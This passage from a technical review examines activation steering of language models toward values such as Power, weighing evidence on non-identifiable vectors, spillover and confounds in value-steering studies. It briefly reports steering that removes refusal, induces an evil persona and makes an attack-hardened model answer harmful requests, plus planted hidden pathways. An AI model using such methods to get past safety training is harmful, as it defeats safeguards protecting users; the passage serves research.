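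Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on real models, using steering vectors built from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message. They added random perpendicular vectors to these and scored the generated text for the trait. Scores under the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. In another test they compared $v$ with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference in scores stayed below 0.27 standard deviations.

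Equal effects mean little unless $v$ itself had a large effect, and there are strong signs that it didn't. An earlier version of the paper, on formality, politeness and humour, reports that the random perpendicular vector was 96 to 102 percent as effective as $v$ when it replaced $v$ entirely. A random vector is unlikely to make text formal, polite or funny, so it is more likely that neither vector changed the scores much.

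The logit results are no stronger evidence. Adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits 49 to 90 percent as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector did, so the addition had a substantial effect. In the latest version, $v$ itself often shifts the logits no more than the perpendicular vector does, though the perpendicular vector was supposed to be inert. The mathematical point still holds, but these experiments don't show that it describes successful steering.

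In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that more than one vector can be effective. They built vectors from the same examples in seven prompt formats, and the vectors from every format had a positive effect on average. Performance was similar across formats, but the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports something similar for function vectors. Those extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same task can be nearly perpendicular, even though they can drive the task.

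When two vectors have a cosine of 0.07, less than half a percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. They may share a small component that produces their effects, or they may act through different later computations. Comparing their effects on the output can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt could produce exactly the state that steering creates. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they reach only countably many points in a continuous space. Take a steered activation $h + \alpha v$ and the natural activation $h'$ that some other prompt produces, and define

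$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h'(\Theta) - h(\Theta) - \alpha v(\Theta) \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights. The function $g$ is zero exactly when the two activations match.

For the transformers that the proof covers, activations are real-analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a Taylor series reproduces them around every point. A difference-in-means vector is a combination of activations, so it is also real-analytic, and so is $g$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is not zero, so the second case holds. A model that starts from random weights therefore has probability zero of an exact match, and ordinary training for a finite number of steps preserves this. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely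 differ at the next.

The result is limited to exact equality. It holds even for $\alpha = 0.000001$, a push too small to matter. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and one of them might produce a state so close to the steered one that the later layers respond the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although their experimental results held for one quantised model.

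The experiments provide some evidence about near matches. In three models of roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, Mishra and colleagues subtracted a vector for refusal or added one for an evil persona. A search procedure that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, token by token, recovered the natural prompts but failed on the first token of every steered one. The search considers only prompts of the same length and, at the first position, only single tokens with no context. When the researchers set it to accept the nearest tokens, it usually returned the original prompt, and the model gave its normal, unsteered answer to that prompt. So the nearest natural state they found didn't produce the steered behavior.

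They also got a small Llama model to answer harmful requests by putting up to 64 examples of such answers in the prompt. As they added examples, the activations moved further from those produced by steering, even though the model became more likely to comply. Steering and prompting seem to have produced similar behaviour through different activations. So if a Power vector makes a model take over a budget, a prompt that leads to the same choice may not produce the same internal state.

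Staying close to natural states can also make steering less informative. In the toy model, adding $(1, 0)$ would distinguish the two versions, because it moves choices only in SHARED. But ordinary prompts rarely raise $h_1$ without also raising $h_2$, so adding $(1, 0.9)$ seems more natural, even though it can't distinguish the versions. On a scale that takes the correlation between $h_1$ and $h_2$ into account (the Mahalanobis distance), adding $(1, 0.9)$ moves an activation by 1 unit and adding $(1, 0)$ moves it by 2.3.

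How later layers respond to a changed activation matters more than how far it is from its natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions routinely take activations outside that distribution. This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the difference, or it can activate hidden pathways and trigger dormant behaviour.

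Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect the harmful cases. In four language models, they planted pathways that, much like $h_3$, stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then ran 1.4 million interventions, including mean-difference steering at various strengths, on one task that required choosing between "is" and "are" and another that required choosing between "he" and "she". Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successes depended on them. On the "he" or "she" task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes, so a check that flagged interventions far from natural activations would have flagged the wrong ones.

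In a check that worked better, Liu and Chen held each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This was good at exposing planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their range. The figure was about 30 percent for one kind of intervention in Qwen2.5 7B on the "is" or "are" task, but the experimenters had deliberately excluded the direction that normally carries the information. Hidden pathways therefore seem to be a rare problem for simple grammatical choices, as far as this check can detect them. Choices about values may draw on much more of the network, so the rate may not be as low for them.

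### Inputs on which steering backfires

The toy model is unrealistic in at least one respect, which is that a given push has the same effect on every prompt. Braun and colleagues measured how much effects vary in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set they built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Their measure was

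$$m(x) = \text{logit of the answer that shows the behaviour} - \text{logit of the other answer}$$

and the effect of steering on question $x$ is the change in $m(x)$. Steering raised $m$ on average, but it lowered $m$ on about a third of the questions, making the intended behaviour less likely. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent between sets.

The upper end of that range is less alarming than it looks. Braun and colleagues counted every decrease, however small, and a vector with no systematic effect would lower $m$ on about half the questions. A set at 50 percent may simply be one where steering doesn't work. Where the average effect is clearly positive, reversals are more interesting. For small pushes,

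$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha \, g(x) \cdot v$$

where $g(x)$ is now the gradient, the direction in which $m$ increases fastest for that question. Since $v$ is constant, a reversal means that $g(x)$ has turned far enough for the same push to work against the behaviour. An average can easily hide this. If $m$ rises by 1 on 350 questions and falls by 1 on 150, the mean effect is a respectable $+0.4$, although the vector was sufficient for the intended change on only 70 percent of the questions.

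Braun and colleagues found two predictors of how reliably steering works. Each training example gives a difference between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when activations with the behaviour separated cleanly from those without it along the steering vector.

A longer study of the same model and datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), attributes the failures to a mismatch between a constant vector and a behaviour that the model may represent nonlinearly. Another explanation, from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), is that the difference between two activations mixes several overlapping concepts, so the effect of steering depends on the sample.

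I don't think the existing results strongly favour one explanation over the other. Either would be a problem for a value such as Power, which might involve taking charge of a budget in one scenario and resisting a manager's orders in another. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and the share of reversals could be quite different in current models or in open-ended replies.

### Comparing steering vectors with learned features

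If a steering vector is the model's direction for a concept, a method that looks for the model's directions without starting from that concept should find a similar one. The usual method is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers commonly have a language model label each feature from examples of text that activate it.

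Shukla made this comparison for 950 concepts in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each vector, Shukla checked whether the features for its concept were among the top 20 in the vector's decomposition. The recovery rate was never above 0.4 percent, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from the analytical methods overlapped with some features, mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

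One objection is that the dictionary might not contain the concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a vision dictionary with 65,536 features that, despite training on the image collection ImageNet, lacked 27 to 45 percent of the ImageNet-related concepts in two lists. This objection has less force against Shukla, who drew many of the concepts from *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). The concepts in that benchmark all began as labels of sparse-autoencoder features for Gemma 2.

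The autoencoder features' labels may not be accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the features did worse than difference-in-means vectors both at detecting the labelled concept and at steering towards it. If a feature labelled "courage" detects courage less well than the steering vector does, a mismatch between them is at least as much evidence against the feature as against the vector.

The decomposition can also mislead because sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a sum of features in positive amounts, while a steering vector is often a difference between two averages. A Power vector might consist of more "taking charge" and less "deferring to others", and the second part would need a negative amount, which a sparse autoencoder cannot assign.

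*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns against decomposing the vectors directly, though it also cites an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing apparently irrelevant features sometimes improved steering. That suggests the features can help identify parts of a vector that don't contribute to steering. Shukla's result is a good reason not to call a vector the model's representation of a concept just because it changes behaviour. It's much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the vector, since nobody has an independently verified list of the model's features to compare the vector with.

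### When a reliable effect is enough

Someone who only wants a model to seek less power could reasonably disregard most of this. Aspirin relieves headaches even though no headache comes from a lack of aspirin. Similarly, a steering vector could be useful for control even if other vectors worked equally well, no prompt could produce the steered state, and no autoencoder feature resembled the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar concession when they describe non-identifiability as a problem for interpreting representations rather than for their function.

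I think this reply is correct about control, but it implies that we should measure reliability, where steering has a mixed record. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the target concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that failed completely on one scored zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. One new steering method was competitive with them, but difference-in-means steering scored much lower.

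Steering can still work where a simple textual method fails. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training against attacks on its internal activations. Making its replies begin with "Here" never got it to answer harmful requests, but steering did 91 percent of the time. Anyone relying on steering for control would also need to know what else the vector changes, including the model's other values.

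Monitoring requires even less of a direction, because adding the vector doesn't need to have any effect. Difference-in-means vectors were among the best concept detectors in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But people want monitors partly for situations they haven't been able to test, where it matters why a direction predicts behaviour. In SEPARATE, if a new kind of prompt raises $h_2$ alone, the model's choices will shift towards Power, but the score from a monitor that reads $h_1$ won't change.

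## Effects of value steering outside the target value

Suppose a Power vector raises a model's rating of "It is important to me to be in charge" from 2 to 4 on a six-point scale. A vector that has little to do with power could give the same result by making the model agree more with any statement, be more positive about everything, or comply more readily with whatever the prompt seems to call for. Vectors built from instructions to hold a value may have some of these effects, since *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that they carry extra information.

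A steering vector that damages the model can still appear to raise the target value. A model that picks digits at random averages 3.5 on a six-point scale, so any value it previously rated at 2 appears to gain 1.5 points on average. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reports that some of the strongest settings degraded a Qwen model, so changes in behaviour at those settings could simply reflect the damage. Researchers therefore need to know what else changed before they can interpret a change in a target value such as Power.

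Steering usually changes many behaviours besides its target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as taking initiative. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. About 64 percent of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, which ran from terse replies to elaborate ones. In unsteered replies the largest pattern explained at most 10 percent, so the models' ordinary habits don't account for it. The behaviours studied were mostly habits of style, but the study used difference-in-means vectors, which many researchers also use for values.

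### A specificity table

A researcher adds a Power vector to a model and records how many points the model's score on each of the ten Schwartz values moves on a six-point scale. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Value | Change | Change minus 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Achievement | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Hedonism | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Stimulation | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Self-direction | +1.0 | −0.1 |
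| Universalism | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Benevolence | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Tradition | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Conformity | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Security | +1.3 | +0.2 |

The nine values other than Power rose by 9.9 points in total, or 1.1 on average. That leaves

$$1.4 - 1.1 = 0.3$$

points specific to Power. A paper that reported only the first row would make the effect look almost five times as large.

Effects on choices need a separate table. Suppose the same vector also moves the model's choices 1.4 points towards Power and 1.1 points towards the average other value. Statements and choices have then moved together, but most of that movement is not specific to Power. The only evidence for a shared Power variable is the 0.3-point difference between Power and the average other value, found in both statements and choices. Both differences could easily be noise if the researcher tested only a few dozen prompts.

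### Spillover that the theory predicts

A vector that changed Power and nothing else would be odd from the standpoint of Schwartz's theory. If values form a circle, a model that comes to care more about power should also care somewhat more about achievement and less about universalism. To separate this predicted spillover from the rest, one can write the change in value $j$ as

$$\Delta_j = c + p\cos\theta_j + e_j$$

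where $\theta_j$ is the angle between value $j$ and Power on the circle, $c$ is a change common to all the values, $p$ is the size of the change that follows the circle, and $e_j$ is whatever remains. With ten values spaced evenly, 36 degrees apart, the least-squares fit to the invented table gives $c = 1.13$ and $p = 0.25$.

Universalism lies opposite Power, where the cosine is −1, so the fit predicts a change of $1.13 - 0.25 = 0.88$, compared with 0.8 in the table. Universalism rose, but less than the other values, as one would expect from a small Power effect combined with a large general one. With $c = 0$, it would have fallen. General agreement can explain $c$ but not $p$, because it raises opposed values as much as compatible ones. A large $e_j$, such as a jump in Tradition alone, would be spillover that neither general agreement nor the theory predicts.

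Side effects are also often asymmetric, which the circle does not predict, since the angle between Power and Universalism is the same in both directions. When *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two Schwartz values at once, opposed values traded off against each other, but often one dominated, as Conformity did over Hedonism. Ong and colleagues found effects of opposite sign in 18 to 26 percent of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

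### Testing value vectors against Schwartz's circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of predicted spillover. They used a finer list of 20 values, which splits Power into dominance and resources, for example. For each value, they drew 200 questions from a new collection of about 26,000. Each question had two answers, one supporting a claim by appealing to the value and the other arguing against the claim or the value's relevance to it. The simplest of their seven methods took the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of answer.

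Three other methods started from this contrast in activations. The remaining three searched for a vector that makes the supporting answer more likely. Abootorabi and colleagues ran all seven on Qwen3.5 9B, before and after instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), and on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran the difference-in-means method on 14 pretrained models from seven families.

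To compare the vectors with the circle, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and computed the cosine between every pair. They then rank-correlated these 190 cosines with the theoretical cosines $\cos(18° \cdot k)$, where $k$ is the number of steps between two values on the circle. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3.5 9B and the accuracy gain, which is the increase in how often the steered pretrained model picked the supporting answer for the target value.

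| Method | Starts from | Accuracy gain (points) | Match with circle, pretrained | Match with circle, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | activations | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference in means | activations | 11.7 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | activations | 9.7 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BiPO | output | 8.9 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | output | 9.6 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
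| COLD-Steer | output | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| No steering (average activations) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |

OPT and SphericalSteer raised the target value about equally, but only SphericalSteer's vectors resembled the circle. The comparison is harder to interpret on Llama, where difference in means raised the target value by 17.6 points and the three output-based methods raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5. With difference in means, the match to the circle rose with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Instruction tuning roughly halved the match, which matters because most people use instruction-tuned models.

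The best correlation, 0.51, accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. Abootorabi and colleagues give it a p-value below $10^{-13}$, but this is calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the values' names and recomputing the correlation many times would be a fairer test. Many of the source arguments also have several value labels, which could make the vectors for neighbouring values similar. In a sample that favoured arguments with one label, though about half still had several, the match for difference in means on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The match for unsteered activations fell too, so the change in sample may explain some of the drop. The main pattern still held with a fresh sample of questions and with a full paraphrase of every question and answer.

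In the second half of the study, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on each of the other 19, which gave 380 effects per method. Some vectors raise accuracy on every value, and accuracy on some values is easy to raise, so they subtracted the average effect for each vector and for each measured value. They then grouped the effects by the distance between the two values on the circle and checked whether the group averages fell as distance increased. On Qwen, the rank correlations were 0.33 to 0.83 for the methods that start from activations and 0.08 to 0.20 for the others. On Llama, they were 0.43 to 0.99 for the activation-based methods and below zero for the others. Each correlation summarises only ten group averages. The individual effects are also coarse, because accuracy is measured on only 20 test questions, a tenth of 200, so one changed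 answer moves it by 5 percentage points.

People wrote most of the supporting answers and a language model wrote most of the opposing ones, so every vector may contain a difference between human and machine prose. Subtracting the averages removes that difference if it is the same for all 20 values.

But the subtraction also removes general approval and agreement, which make a single value hard to interpret. In the invented table, it turns Universalism's rise of 0.8 into a fall of 0.3. *Steering Geometry* concludes that steering towards one value suppresses opposing values, but the centred scores only support the claim that opposing values do worse than average. They can't show whether those values fell or rose less than average.

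A model could also reproduce the circle without holding any values, by learning from text which values people mention together. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found a similar structure in word meanings. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly, and the cosines between the directions closely followed the correlations in a survey of 1,750 people. Making the representation of a word more "beautiful" also changed how the model rated that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. These results don't imply that the model prefers one end of a scale to the other, such as soft things to hard ones.

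Cosines predicted spillover less well in Ong and colleagues' study than in Kozlowski and Boutyline's, explaining at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues scored whole replies, while Kozlowski and Boutyline measured only the probabilities of two opposite words, which left fewer ways for an effect to spread. Steering with one value vector may therefore affect another value in open-ended text, even if the two vectors have a low cosine.

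### A single axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) describe a direction that may be part of the common component. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," recorded the activation at the last token, and applied principal component analysis to the activations from a roughly balanced set of supported and opposed statements. At layer 28, the first component explained 26 percent of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer. They named it the *valence-assent axis* because it seemed to cover both what the model considers good and what it accepts as true.

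Besides changing the model's opinions, steering along this axis made it classify news headlines as more positive or more negative, and shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect". Choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana" did not change significantly, so the effect wasn't just general disruption. Steering also affected factual answers, including judgements of whether one word comes before another in the alphabet.

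When the model was prompted to give an explanation before its answer, steering changed the explanation too. When it was steered towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house", the model wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, its explanation stressed their differences when it was steered towards "no" and their shared classification when it was steered towards "yes". Lu and colleagues repeated the main tests on eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering against the correct answer on factual questions produced more arguments that were consistent but false in all eight.

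"True" here means what the model accepts as true. Gemma 2 9B did no better than chance on simple questions about the order of letters. Its scores on the corresponding axis perfectly separated its yes answers from its no answers, but separated true statements from false ones much less well.

A general endorsement axis could make a "Power vector" work. A difference-in-means vector that contrasts endorsing power with dismissing it contains endorsement in general as well as anything specific to Power. Adding it makes the model more likely to agree that being in charge is important, and more likely to answer yes to a decision prompt such as "Should one partner take control of the budget?" Both the statement and the choice move towards Power, even if the vector contains nothing specific to power.

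Reversing the proposal distinguishes the two explanations. If steering strengthened the model's preference for power, the model should become less willing to say yes to "Should all the partners share control?", whereas it should become more willing if steering made it endorse everything more. Asking the model to choose between the two plans should also cancel much of the general increase in endorsement, as long as the prompt doesn't present either plan as the proposal.

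Lu and colleagues would object to calling the axis a confound. They compare it to the neuroscience idea that the brain converts different rewards into a common currency to compare them. On this view, the model judges policies, headlines and factual claims on one scale, and the directions other researchers have found for truth or sentiment may be projections of it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the scale emerges in pretraining because human language links truth, value and agreement. The scale would then be part of how the model produces statements and makes decisions.

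The steering results support the idea of some shared mechanism, since an axis derived from political statements changed answers about the alphabet. The correlations between scores are weaker evidence than they look. Scores on the political axis correlated at 0.995 with scores on a separate axis derived from true and false statements about letters, but the axes themselves correlated at only 0.64. For an axis derived from positive and negative words, the scores correlated at 0.96 and the axes at 0.56. As in the toy model, even directions at right angles can give strongly correlated scores, and this will happen here if both axes separate the items the model accepts from those it rejects.

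General evaluation may also be less unified than a single axis suggests. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cites a 2025 argument that sycophancy consists of several components with separate directions and effects. Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the axis, it would be a shared representation of endorsement, and the model could still have entirely separate variables for stated and enacted Power. A preference vector described later raises a similar issue because it also affects truth judgements and refusals.

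### Measurements for a steering study

A study that claims to have changed a value needs at least these measurements, taken at the same steering strength as the main result:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Non-target values, in both statements and choices | a general rise, or the pattern of gains and losses that Schwartz's circle predicts |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of true and false claims | lost knowledge, or a shift towards saying yes |
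| Agreement with arbitrary claims, such as "Meeting rooms should have blue chairs", and with their opposites | agreement that doesn't depend on content |
| Fluency and relevance of free text | damage to competence |
| Effects of random vectors of equal length | disruption that any push of that size would cause |

Evaluations should report accuracy on true and false claims separately. Say a model starts at 90 percent on both, and steering takes it to 98 percent on true claims and 60 percent on false ones. The model has mainly become more likely to accept claims, but the drop in overall accuracy from 90 to 79 percent would look like lost knowledge. A sentiment test on neutral text would also help detect a change in emotional tone.

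Researchers should use fluency to choose steering strengths before the main experiment. For each vector, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths that produced no degenerate text. They then measured behaviour at five strengths within that range and fitted a line, so the result did not depend on a single extreme setting. The three-part rating from Wu and colleagues described earlier would also work, as long as studies report the parts separately, because a combined score can stay the same when a gain in the target concept offsets a loss of fluency.

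Random vectors must have the same length as the value vector because a vector's length affects scores as well as its direction. In the experiments of Ong and colleagues, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, far less than the typical significant side effect. This rules out the explanation that any vector of that length would have caused the side effects, but general approval could still explain them, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will contain almost none of it.

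A tougher comparison uses a vector of equal length built from endorsements and rejections of claims unrelated to values. If this vector moves Power ratings and budget choices as far as the Power vector does, there is little reason to attribute those changes to Power. The researcher can also remove the endorsement direction from the Power vector and steer with what remains. But removing one direction may not be enough. The valence-assent and letter-order axes overlap by about 41 percent (the square of 0.64), so removing one would leave about 59 percent of the other's squared length.

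## Wording, answer format and value instructions as confounds

General endorsement is only one of the things that can enter a difference-in-means vector along with the value. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of features, each with a strength $f_k$ and a direction $d_k$. Then

$$v = \sum_k \big(\mathrm{mean}(f_k \mid \text{property present}) - \mathrm{mean}(f_k \mid \text{property absent})\big)\, d_k$$

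Say a researcher contrasts 500 plans that favour power with 500 that reject it. On average, the Power feature is 0.5 higher in the first set. The word "power" appears in 80 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second, and every plan in the first set carries the label A. If the word and the letter each count as a feature with strength 1 when present, the vector is

$$v = 0.5\, d_{\text{Power}} + 0.7\, d_{\text{word}} + 1.0\, d_{\text{letter}}$$

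If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length is $0.25 + 0.49 + 1 = 1.74$, and Power accounts for 14 percent of it. More examples make the three averages more precise but don't shrink the differences in words and letters.

Counterbalancing, which gives half the plans in each set the label A and the other half B, removes the letter term and raises Power's share to 34 percent. It works fully only if the letter has the same effect on every plan. Length enters a vector in the same way as the letter, and it may matter a lot, since most of the side effects Ong and colleagues measured followed a single pattern from terse to elaborate replies.

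### Option texts that differ in content

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 12 Chinese Social Values, including patriotism, integrity and the rule of law. A language model wrote dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one action that upheld the value and one that sacrificed it. Graduate students kept 14,400 of these dilemmas, and the team translated them from Chinese into five other languages. Each value's vector was the difference in means between the actions that upheld it and those that sacrificed it.

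In Qwen3 8B, the activations for the two kinds of action formed separable clusters. Projections onto the vectors classified 84 percent of held-out actions correctly, ranging from 75 to 92 percent across values. Xu and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that models encode value-related behaviour internally.

However, as with the value probes of Zhang and colleagues, the labels don't depend on what the model prefers. A model that always chose to take a bribe would still represent taking it differently from reporting it, because the two sentences describe different acts. If a probe can separate the texts by their activations, that is therefore evidence that the model distinguishes their content. To look for endorsement, a researcher could keep the dilemma and both options fixed, sample many answers, and compare the activations from runs that end in different choices.

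Endorsement can vary while the content stays the same. One dilemma in the study concerns developing a mountain area for tourism in the name of local governments' freedom. Mistral 7B rated how well this matched its own choice at 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

The option letters may also have affected the steering results. The prompt that generated the dilemmas always put the action that upheld the value first, as option A, and the *support rate* is the probability of choosing option A. Unless the researchers swapped the order later, steering that pushed the model towards the letter A would raise this rate. But it should raise the rate about equally for all 12 values. In Chinese, steering Qwen3 8B raised the support rate by 15.6 points for the rule of law and lowered it by 0.2 points for freedom, so the letter can't explain the whole result.

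In the study's other measure, the model sees only option A and rates how closely it matches the choice the model would make. Anything that makes the model more agreeable will raise this score. Without steering, Qwen3 8B averaged 89 in Chinese, apparently as a percentage of the maximum, but its probability of choosing the upholding action was only 63 percent when it also saw the alternative. Vectors built from Chinese text raised the agreement score in five other languages too, so they probably don't depend on particular Chinese words, but a general tendency to agree would also carry over to other languages.

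The best evidence of a wider effect comes from 371 open-ended questions in FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark. Steering made the answers more harmless in all four categories tested, even though the prompts contained no answer letters or rating scales. It may have strengthened the values or just made the models more cautious.

### Vectors from instructed and uninstructed replies

Many researchers build value vectors by telling a model to hold the value, which adds another difference between the prompts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares vectors built with and without such an instruction. The researchers had models answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations in two conditions. In the *intrinsic* condition, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was empty. In the *prompted* condition, it contained an instruction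 to prioritise one of the ten Schwartz values.

GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies in each condition into those that expressed the value and those that did not. It agreed with human annotators on 91.5 percent of a sample of 300 items. Activations were averaged over all the tokens of each reply, and the difference in means between the two groups gave each value one intrinsic and one prompted vector.

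Even the intrinsic condition does not control for every difference between the two groups of replies, which can answer different questions. In the paper's example for Achievement, the reply that expresses the value gives numbered steps for getting a higher salary, while the other advises someone who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity. A vector built from many such replies may encode career advice and list formatting along with Achievement.

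The words that each vector makes more likely suggest that this happened. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intrinsic Power vector promoted "strategic", "industry", "market" and "business". The part of the intrinsic Tradition vector not shared with the prompted one promoted "famous", "tourist" and "romantic", perhaps because many of the relevant questions were about travel.

In the prompted condition, the system prompt comes before both groups of replies, so much of its wording should cancel in the subtraction. The resulting vector contrasts replies that carried out the instruction with replies that didn't, so it mixes the value with compliance. Value words can also enter through the replies, since a model told to value security will often write about security. The prompted Security vector mostly promoted words such as "safety", "security" and "protect".

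To isolate each vector's contribution, the researchers removed its component along the other vector. They steered Qwen2.5 7B with the original and reduced vectors while it answered Schwartz's questionnaires on a six-point scale. They also had it answer in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gain in points across the ten values.

| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, English | Free text, five languages |
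|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, prompted part removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, intrinsic part removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

This step shortens both vectors by the same proportion at a given layer, so the shortening can't explain why the intrinsic vector kept 12 percent of its effect on the English questionnaire while the prompted vector kept 54 percent. The prompted vector seems to contain something else that raises ratings.

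The prompted vector's advantage on the questionnaire disappears in free text, where the intrinsic vector kept 55 percent of its effect in English and the prompted vector kept 46 percent. Much of what the instruction adds may therefore concern how the model uses a rating scale. Two of the five system-prompt templates resembled questionnaires. One gave the value a score of 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, and another contained a multiple-choice item with the answer "Strongly agree" filled in. However, Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this pattern. At the weaker of two steering strengths, its intrinsic vector lost most of its effect in both formats. The researchers also used the questionnaire to choose layers and steering strengths, which probably inflates the questionnaire gains a little.

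The vectors also change behavior in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with no questionnaire scale. Steering Qwen2.5 7B with the intrinsic and prompted Power vectors raised its power-seeking score by 6.6 and 11.3 percent, respectively, while the Benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3 percent.

### The component that instructions add

Subtracting a value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector gives a *delta vector*, which contains what changed when the model received the instruction. If each instruction affected only its own value, the ten delta vectors should have little in common. Their mean pairwise cosine was 0.476. For ten vectors of length 1, the squared length of their average is then

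$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.476}{10} = 0.53$$

so about half of their squared length lies along a common direction. This fits the researchers' estimate that the mean direction accounts for 48 to 68 percent of the variance. Roughly half of what the instruction to value power adds is also what the instruction to value benevolence adds. Steering along this common component made models comply more with instructions unrelated to values.

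The researchers interpret the component as a general mechanism for following the system prompt. Because it is the difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors, some of it could also come from something present only in the intrinsic vectors, such as the topics of the questions. Either way, any Power vector built by telling a model to value power will contain this component. A model steered with that vector may rate being in charge more highly because it has become more willing to go along with the prompt.

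Naming the value in the instructions doesn't seem to explain most of the prompted vectors' narrow vocabulary. The researchers replaced the value names with descriptions of conduct based on questionnaire items, such as seeking out difficult tasks for Achievement. They then measured how widely each vector spread its effect over the vocabulary. The original prompted vectors scored 0.141, those from the reworded instructions 0.159 and the intrinsic ones 0.313, so rewording closed about a tenth of the gap. This control tests only the choice of words, and the compliance component would need a separate test.

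### A shared axis that always exists

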